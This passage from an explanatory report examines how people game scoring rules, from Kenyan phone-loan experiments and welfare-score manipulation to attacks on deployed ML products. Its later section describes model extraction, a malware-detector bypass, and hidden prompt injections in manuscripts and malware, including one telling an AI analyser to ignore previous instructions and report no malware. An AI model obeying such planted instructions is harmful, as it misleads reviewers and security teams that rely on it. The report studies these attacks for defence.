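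The robust rule may give a feature more weight, rather than less, if the people who deserve larger loans also find the feature easier to change, because a large change is then a good sign. In the Kenyan experiment, however, the researchers could explain little of the variation in gaming ability, and most of the correction came from accounting for that variation as noise.

Many firms retrain their rules on recent data instead of modelling how people respond to them. In the example, people's reaction to β = 3 raises the variance of the observed feature from 1 to 1 + 3² = 10, so the next regression sets β = 3/10 = 0.3. The lower weight removes most of the gaming, so the regression after that raises β to about 2.75. The weight ends up alternating between about 2.6 and 0.4. Each new rule fits the previous round's data well but not the behaviour it causes.

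Björkegren and colleagues found the same kind of alternation in a simulation with three features. When they simulated retraining with the Kenyan data, the retrained rule came close to the strategy-robust rule after about four rounds and then got worse. The decline was small for income, but for intelligence the rule ended up worse than if the firm had never retrained it.

In simulations, dropping the features that were easiest to game sometimes made the rules less accurate, and the robust rules, which kept some of these features, did better.

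### What happened when people saw the formula

In the last phase, the app offered rewards such as up to 1,000 shillings for anyone it predicted to be a high earner. The researchers randomized whether the payment followed an ordinary rule or a strategy-robust one, and whether the participant could see the formula. Participants who could see it also got a calculator with sliders that showed how much they would earn for different numbers of calls and texts. The researchers limited each rule to three features so that people could read it on a small screen.

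The ordinary income rule started at about 301 shillings, added 0.625 for each call made and 0.065 for each text received, and subtracted 0.395 for each text sent. The robust rule added 0.542 for each call made, subtracted 0.107 for each text sent, and subtracted 0.121 for each text sent or received in the evening. It had no separate term for texts received. The easiest way for a participant to look rich was to stop texting, and this usually earned her less under the robust rule than under the ordinary one.

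Across all the rules, 75% of the estimated changes in behaviour were in the direction the formula rewarded when participants could see it, compared with 38% when they knew only what the app was trying to guess. Most of these estimates were not statistically significant on their own, but the 38% figure suggests that people who had to guess the formula often guessed wrong, as the simulated borrowers did in *Strategic Classification in the Dark*.

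The table shows the typical error in the payments, measured as the square root of the mean squared error.

| Target and rule | Secret formula | Disclosed formula |
|---|---|---|
| All targets, ordinary rule | $3.78 | $4.64 |
| All targets, strategy-robust rule | $3.71 | $4.13 |
| Income only, ordinary rule | $3.55 | $3.68 |
| Income only, strategy-robust rule | $3.53 | $3.48 |

Disclosing the ordinary rules raised the typical error by 23% (standard error 5.9 percentage points). Disclosing strategy-robust rules instead would raise it by 9.3% (standard error 4.2 points), compared with keeping the ordinary rules secret. Switching therefore removed 59% of the increase in error from disclosure, although this share is also uncertain (standard error almost 19 points).

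The 9.3% reflects both the error that disclosure adds and the error that a better rule removes. If the operator already used strategy-robust rules in secret, disclosing them would raise the error from $3.71 to $4.13, or 11%. The researchers had originally planned to report the mean squared error, which gives large mistakes more weight. By that measure, disclosure raises the error by 51% if the operator keeps the ordinary rules and by 19% if it switches to robust ones.

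Earlier versions of the study gave somewhat different results. The 2020 version, *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning*, reported a loss from disclosure of 23% for ordinary rules and about 8% for robust ones. The July 2023 version, *Training Machine Learning to Anticipate Manipulation*, reported losses of 17% for ordinary rules and 6% for robust ones, and under 8% for the move from secret to disclosed rules. All the versions found that robust rules lost less than half as much as ordinary ones, so that finding is more dependable than the exact percentages.

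When the rules were disclosed, robust rules outperformed ordinary ones by a statistically significant margin for all targets together (p = 0.021), but the difference was not significant for income alone (p = 0.495). Disclosing the ordinary income rule raised its error by only about 4%, so most of the average increase in error came from other targets. According to the appendix, the researchers chose targets partly because the ordinary and robust rules for them differed substantially. Such targets are probably more sensitive to gaming than most, so disclosure may add less error elsewhere, and robust rules may help less.

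### How far the Kenyan figures apply to a lender

The phone use recorded by the app explained only about 3% of the variation in income or intelligence, probably because the participants were similar and the app observed them only briefly. When a feature predicts little, a regression gives it little weight, so people gain little by changing it. A lender with a more informative rule would give applicants a stronger incentive to game it, and could lose more accuracy if they did.

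The average payout was close to the typical Kenyan phone loan of $4.80, but participants kept the money, whereas borrowers have to repay it. A $4 reward is therefore a much stronger incentive than a $4 loan. But a good score on a lending app may lead to larger loans later, and a mortgage applicant has far more at stake than anyone in the experiment.

The experiment tested secrecy under easier conditions than a real lending market would. The final phase lasted only about two months, and the researchers never gave participants a secret rule for a target after showing them the formula for it. Real borrowers can apply for years and share what they learn with friends. The secret rules' low errors show how well such rules work while they stay secret, but the experiment didn't test how long that would be.

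Even when the rules were secret, the robust ones did at least as well as ordinary ones, with a typical error of $3.71 compared with $3.78. The difference is small enough to be due to chance, but it suggests that a lender can use a strategy-robust rule to guard against a leak without losing much accuracy while the rule remains secret. On behaviour from weeks without incentives, the robust rules' error was only $0.08 higher.

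The researchers' model predicted the error of disclosed robust rules more accurately than that of disclosed ordinary rules. For robust rules, it predicted an error of $4.02, and the actual error was $4.13. For ordinary rules, it predicted $7.78, and the actual error was $4.64. The model correctly identified the better rule but greatly overestimated the damage from gaming the other one. A lender that relied on such a model to decide whether to disclose its rule might keep it secret unnecessarily.

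Few lenders will run months of experiments to measure what each feature costs to change. Björkegren and colleagues tried a cheaper method, asking 171 people, including researchers and online workers in the United States, to predict how Kenyans would respond to different rewards. The predictions correlated only loosely with the experimental costs (0.30). But in a simulation, using them to design the disclosed income rule reduced its error from $3.88 to $3.64, compared with $3.59 using the experimental costs. The predictions made almost no difference to the rule for intelligence. For some targets, rough estimates of which features are easy to change may therefore provide much of the benefit of experiments.

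### Colombia's poverty index

Colombia used a poverty score to decide which families could receive welfare benefits. Officials interviewed each family about its living conditions, and a formula turned the answers into a score, with lower scores for poorer families. The cutoff for the main benefits was 47. Camacho and Conover (2011), in *Manipulation of Social Program Eligibility*, analysed about 18 million records from the system and found that a sharp jump in the number of families appeared at exactly 47 points after local officials received the formula.

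A jump of this kind can reveal manipulation even if nobody knows which families' answers are false. Suppose that honest answers would put 1,000 families at each score near the cutoff, and that officials move 300 families from each of the three scores just above it to the three just below, to improve their chances. There will then be 700 families at each of the three scores above the cutoff and 1,300 at each of the three below. An investigator can estimate that about 900 families were moved, but can't tell which of the 3,900 just below the cutoff they are.

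Other explanations fit the pattern less well. A recession would lower scores across the whole range, not create a jump at 47. If the formula tended to produce scores just below 47, the jump would have appeared before officials received the formula. Families could have hidden possessions on their own, and Camacho and Conover mention anecdotes of people moving assets or borrowing children for the interview. But a family that didn't know the formula could not have aimed for a score just below the cutoff, and would often have ended up far below it or still above it.

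Officials were the main suspects because they had the formula and controlled the interviews. Camacho and Conover also found families whose recorded answers were suspiciously similar. Separate families would be unlikely to invent the same answers, but an official could copy one qualifying set onto other forms. Of the families with similar answers, 97% scored below 47 and 91% were interviewed after 1997. Both percentages should be compared with those for the other records, because many honest families in a poverty programme score below the cutoff and the number of interviews varied from year to year.

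The jump at the cutoff was larger in places with closely contested mayoral elections, where politicians had more reason to trade benefits for votes, and smaller where more people read newspapers or belonged to community organisations. Secrecy had not prevented every kind of abuse, because some local politicians had timed interviews to suit elections even before they had the formula, but the formula gave them a more precise method.

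Björkegren and colleagues report that the manipulation corresponded to 7% of Colombia's national health and social security budget. That figure doesn't measure the cost of telling the public how the score works, because the people who received the formula could also write down the answers. In the loan example, this would be like giving the formula to a bank employee who earns a commission on each approval and can type in any income he likes. A lender could prevent much of that by having someone else check the figures, without keeping the formula from applicants.

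### Reassessment in Georgia

Families can also respond to a score by asking to be scored again. The economists McConnell and Millán-Quijano studied this in Georgia, where the government uses a score to choose which households receive a cash benefit. They looked at households close to the cutoff, where those just above it are almost as poor as those just below but don't get the money.

Scoring just above the cutoff raised the share of households that asked for a new assessment from 10% to 30%. These households then reported fewer rural assets. McConnell and Millán-Quijano estimate that the reassessments added 25% to what the state had initially planned to spend on the households they studied.

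A household can respond this way without knowing the formula, as long as it knows that the state refused it and that it can apply again. It can probably guess that owning less will make it look poorer, much as the refused loan applicant can guess that lower utilisation would help. The Georgian result is therefore weak evidence about the effect of publishing a formula, but it shows how strongly people can respond to a refusal when they can reapply.

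A second assessment that favours the household is not necessarily dishonest either. A family that reported a cow at the first interview but not at the second may have hidden it, which is false reporting. It may have sold the cow to qualify, which is a real change that leaves the family worse equipped. Or it may have sold the cow because it needed the money, in which case the new score is more accurate than the old one. If all three occurred, some of the added 25% went to families that the benefit was meant for.

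A state could respond by making reassessment harder, just as a lender can limit repeated applications, but this would also delay help to families whose circumstances have changed. The state could instead check the assets that most often disappear between the two interviews, which would leave most honest families unaffected.

### What experiments and records can prove about disclosure

Of these three studies, only the Kenyan one measures the effect of disclosure directly, because it randomly assigned who saw the formula. It also had an independent record of the correct answer for each participant, so the researchers could measure how much less accurate the payments became. But the study was short, used volunteers and small stakes, and counted only the weeks in which a participant accepted the offer and uploaded her data.

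The Colombian records cover millions of families and benefits that mattered to them, but they include no comparable group of officials who never received the formula, so something else that changed at the same time may have caused the jump. The position of the jump makes this unlikely, since few other events would affect families with 46 and 48 points so differently. The records also can't be used to check how accurate the index was before or after, because nobody independently measured how poor the families were.

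In Georgia, the comparison between households on either side of the cutoff is convincing evidence that refusal leads to more requests for reassessment. But the same disclosure rules applied to both groups, so the comparison can't show how many households would have requested reassessment, or what they would have reported, if they had known more or less about the formula.

Banerjee, Hanna, Olken and Sumarto (2018) worked with the Indonesian government, which added questions about flat-screen televisions to a welfare census in randomly chosen provinces. According to Björkegren and colleagues, the added questions led people to report 16% fewer televisions in a later survey. Banerjee and his colleagues found no change in television sales, so people seem to have lied about their televisions rather than gone without them. The effect faded in later surveys.

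This result is more informative than the missing assets in the Georgian records, because the sales figures show what people bought, not just what they said. Indonesian families learned from the census form that televisions might count against them, and the government could hardly have hidden a question it had to ask. But the sales figures suggest that it could catch false answers by having an interviewer look for a television in a sample of homes. Such a check would not have worked in Kenya, where the calls and texts were real and the records would not have revealed that people had made them for the money.

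## Reported attacks on products in use

In 2019, two security researchers copied the scoring rule of an email filter from its outputs, while companies were using the filter. None of the borrowers or families in the field studies did this. Public information about this and similar cases comes mostly from the researchers and vendors involved, who often disagree about how much an attack achieved.

### The Proofpoint email filter

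Proofpoint sells software that scans its customers' incoming email for spam. The software wrote its scores into each message's header, a block of technical information that mail programs usually hide. Anyone who received a scanned message could read the scores. Sometimes the sender could too, because if he wrote to an address that didn't exist, the customer's mail server might return the message with the scores attached.

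Pearce and Landers (2019), in *Proofpoint Functional Extraction*, describe code that collected scored emails and used them to train a substitute model. They could examine this copy freely to find which wording scored well, then write emails that the real filter would score more favourably. They presented the work at a security conference on 7 September 2019, in a talk that DerbyCon's *42* (2019) describes as covering how attackers could use machine learning. This is the clearest public example of all the steps a broker might take with a lender's model: collecting visible scores, training a copy on them and using the copy to manipulate an input.

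A public catalogue of software flaws listed the problem as CVE-2019-20634 in March 2020. According to OpenCVE (2020), which reproduces the entry, the copy lets an attacker write emails that get better scores, "with a goal of delivering malicious emails". *ATLAS* (2020), the US non-profit MITRE's database of attacks on AI systems, reports that the researchers got past the live filter. Neither entry gives the number of emails they tried or the share that got through.

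The same sequence has worked on commercial translation services. MITRE also describes a group at the University of California, Berkeley, that copied these services using their public interfaces, then used the copy to find inputs that made the Google and Systran websites mistranslate chosen words or leave sentences out.

### How Proofpoint responded

Proofpoint's *Response to CVE-2019-20634* (2020) accepts that the flaw affected every version of the email product but argues that it did little harm. The researchers copied an interim score that the software did not use directly to block spam. Proofpoint updated its spam rules every five minutes, and most customers also used a second engine that adjusted its scoring in real time for each recipient. The copied engine dealt only with spam, while other parts of the product looked for viruses and malware.

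The argument about the second engine is the strongest of these. If every recipient has a different rule, a copy trained on scores from many recipients may not fit any of them well. But Proofpoint claims only that the second engine resists the technique the researchers described. An attacker who knew about the engine might find wording that scores well with most recipients, and the company reports no test of this. Customers who used only the older engine didn't have this protection.

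The other arguments are weaker. An interim score can still affect the final decision, and Proofpoint does not explain how much this one did. Frequent updates help only if they change the behavior the attacker has learned. A new rule that blocks a wave of fake invoices, for example, may leave the scores of ordinary words unchanged.

Proofpoint rated the flaw 3.7 (low) on a standard severity scale from 0 to 10. It counted a small loss of confidentiality, because scores leaked, but no loss of integrity. The dispute is largely about integrity, meaning whether an attacker could tamper with what the filter does. If a small loss of integrity is also counted, the standard formula gives a rating of 4.8 (medium).

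The scale may not suit such flaws. Spring, Galyardt and colleagues (2020), in *On managing vulnerabilities in AI/ML systems*, used it to score the general tendency of trained classifiers to mislabel manipulated inputs. They gave this tendency the maximum score of 10, because the classifier might be steering a car, but doubted that the score was reasonable.

Proofpoint recommended that customers reject mail to non-existent addresses before it reached their own servers, so that senders would no longer get scored messages back. This didn't stop someone with a mailbox at a customer's company from reading the scores on their own mail. Customers could prevent that by removing the scores from the header, which Proofpoint described as optional. It said that removing them didn't affect how well the product worked, since customers mostly used the header to see scoring results in other systems.

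Most of the people who sent and received the email had no use for the filter's score, unlike a refused loan applicant, so hiding it from them did almost no harm. A sender who controls a mailbox behind the filter can still see whether a message arrives, but he must then search for a way past the filter using only yes-or-no answers.

### The Cylance malware detector

Cylance, owned by BlackBerry, sold antivirus software that used a neural network to classify programs as malicious or harmless. On 18 July 2019, the Australian security firm Skylight Cyber announced a way to disguise most malicious programs. Skylight's researchers had analysed the software and noticed that it strongly favoured files resembling a certain video game. When they added text from the game to a malicious file, the software usually classified the file as harmless. The added text didn't affect what the malicious program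 did.

The reported success rates differ. In a summary that the AI Incident Database reproduces, Skylight claims success with all ten of the leading malicious programs of May 2019 and close to 90% of a larger sample of 384. SecurityWeek reports over 83% for the 384 files. *Cylance Antivirus Products Susceptible to Concatenation Bypass* (2019), by the CERT Coordination Center, a US centre that handles reports of software flaws, gives about 85%, as well as 50% from Cylance's own tests. Without knowing which files Cylance tested, nobody can tell whether its result contradicts Skylight's or reflects harder cases. The centre considered the attack easy at either rate.

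Cylance released a fix within three days and installed it automatically. The fix added a check for signs of tampering with a file's features, added a check in the model for features with disproportionate influence, and removed the features that were easiest to manipulate. The company said this fully solved the problem.

The CERT Coordination Center expected the fix to stop the specific text that Skylight had used, but thought the remaining features "almost certainly provide adequate freedom for tampering". It based this on failures of neural networks in other fields, such as face recognition, and acknowledged that it knew of no public evidence on whether the structure of program files made manipulation harder. Its doubt was reasonable, but it had not shown that the repaired product could be fooled. A detector whose score can't fall when someone adds content would have blocked this kind of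 disguise whatever text was added.

Skylight's researchers could study the engine itself, because antivirus software runs on customers' computers. They did not rely on queries as Pearce and Landers did, so hiding scores would not have prevented the attack. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023), a review of reported attacks, finds that making the model harder to fool is most useful when attackers have stolen the model or when the operator has to give it to users. In many other cases, ordinary security measures can greatly reduce the risk. The two products fit this pattern, since Proofpoint's customers could change a mail setting but Cylance had to change its model.

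### Copying Claude through 24,000 accounts

The largest reported campaigns aimed to copy a language model's abilities. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese competitors of training their models on answers from Claude. It counted over 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

| Company | Exchanges | What it was after | How Anthropic says it identified the company |
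|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading | Account metadata that led to specific researchers |
| Moonshot AI | over 3.4 million | Coding, tool use, vision | Metadata that matched public profiles of senior staff |
| MiniMax | over 13 million | Coding, tool use | Metadata, and timing that matched its product plans |

Anthropic doesn't offer Claude commercially in China, so the companies allegedly bought access from resellers who controlled large networks of accounts. One network had more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the copying requests with those of other customers. The average was roughly 700 exchanges per account. An ordinary customer could easily send that many, and a limit of 100 a day would delay each account by only a week.

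Anthropic says it noticed large numbers of similar prompts aimed at a few valuable skills. In DeepSeek's case, accounts also shared payment methods and sent requests in coordinated patterns. Khilar's experiments suggest that such campaigns are hard to recognise, but his monitors could use only the content of the queries. The additional clues may explain how an operator could find them. MiniMax was still collecting answers when Anthropic found its campaign. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax reportedly redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

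None of the three companies had responded publicly when TechInformed reported the accusations. Other US developers made similar complaints that month. According to Just Security, OpenAI told a US House committee that DeepSeek employees had found ways around OpenAI's access restrictions and were systematically collecting its models' answers. Google reported a campaign that had sent its Gemini models more than 100,000 prompts.

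These complaints make it more plausible that large-scale copying took place, but they don't confirm Anthropic's figures. Anthropic mentions support from unnamed industry partners in some cases, but it has not published the logs or metadata. News reports that repeat the figure of 16 million exchanges add no evidence. Some also go beyond the original accusation. Fortune (2026) wrote that Anthropic had accused the companies of violating corporate law, whereas Anthropic's post refers to its terms of service and regional restrictions.

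Anthropic is well placed to count the exchanges because they took place on its own service. Outsiders have more reason to question who was behind the accounts, because they can't examine the evidence. The least certain claim is that the rivals' progress depends "in significant part" on copied abilities. Anthropic does not compare a model trained with Claude's answers to one trained without them. It also uses the accusations to argue for export controls on advanced chips, which would hold back the same competitors.

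These campaigns are also weak evidence about gaming, since the companies apparently wanted to improve their own models rather than find inputs that would fool Claude. DeepSeek's requests for grading came closest to gaming, because Claude's answers could be used to train a model that copies its grading. Anthropic says, however, that DeepSeek used the grades as rewards in training.

### Hidden instructions to AI reviewers

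Some people try to influence an AI system without seeing any of its outputs. In July 2025, the Japanese newspaper Nikkei reported that 17 research manuscripts posted online contained instructions for AI tools to review them favourably, written in white or tiny text so that human readers wouldn't notice. One researcher involved defended the practice as a trap for reviewers who let AI do their work.

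The authors were guessing, because they couldn't improve the wording by trial and error, as an attacker with black-box access could. An author eventually receives the reviews, but usually doesn't know whether a reviewer used AI, which model it was or what the review would have said without the hidden instruction. However, she loses almost nothing by trying unless someone discovers it, so even a small chance of success may tempt her. A job applicant could hide a similar sentence in a CV for the same reason.

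MITRE describes an unfinished malicious program, found in June 2025, that contained a prompt for any AI system analysing it to ignore previous instructions and report that it had found no malware. The security company Check Point tested the prompt on several models and found that it didn't work.

An operator can't stop such attempts by hiding scores or limiting queries, because the attackers don't need to see scores or send many queries. The operator can instead compare the text the model receives with what a person would see on the page, and remove or flag any text the person wouldn't see. This would catch white text in a manuscript, but it wouldn't help with a program's code, which has no visible page to compare.

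### Why reports can't show how common attacks are

Some reports show that somebody tried an attack for gain, but many of the best-known show only that an attack is possible. MITRE labels each case in its database as an exercise or an incident, and 11 of the first 16 are exercises, including the Proofpoint and Cylance cases. The researchers in these cases were testing a product, not trying to deliver spam or infect computers.

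Only one of the five incidents involved someone feeding a predictor a manipulated input to get a decision in their favour. Two people in China got past the face-recognition check of a government tax system by hijacking the camera feed, then issued invoices through a fake company and collected $77 million. The other four incidents included a leaked code repository and a chatbot that users had taught to be offensive.

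Vendors and researchers also choose what to make public. Spring and colleagues point out that a flaw may never get an identifier in the public catalogue if the vendor finds and fixes it internally, or if the person who found it plans to sell or use it. Even published entries may contain little detail. They cite a flaw in Apple's Face ID, which the company fixed by "improving Face ID machine learning models" without explaining further. The Cylance flaw, which let malware through, had no identifier when the CERT Coordination Center published its note, so a search of the catalogue for identifiers could have found the Proofpoint case but missed the Cylance one.

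A security firm that publishes an attack gains attention from a dramatic result, while the vendor wants to reassure its customers. Skylight did not warn Cylance before publishing (Loeb, 2019, *Skylight Says Cylance Can Be Bypassed; Cylance Says, 'Not So Fast, There!'*), so the company and potential attackers learned of the flaw on the same day. A victim may prefer to publish nothing, especially if a report would show others how to repeat the attack.

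The number of reports is therefore weak evidence of the number of attacks. Ten reports could come from 20 attacks if half became public, or from 10,000 if one in a thousand did. A rise in reports could mean that attacks had increased, or only that companies had started to look for them.

Surveys can uncover some unreported cases. In *Machine Learning Security in Industry*, Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2022) surveyed 139 people who worked with machine learning, mostly in Europe and the United States. Some reported evasion or tampering with training data, but such attacks appeared to be less common than ordinary security incidents. The participants were volunteers recruited through personal contacts and online groups, including one for users of a toolkit for testing attacks on models. People in that group may be more likely than others to notice an attack, but they too could report only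 the attacks they knew about.
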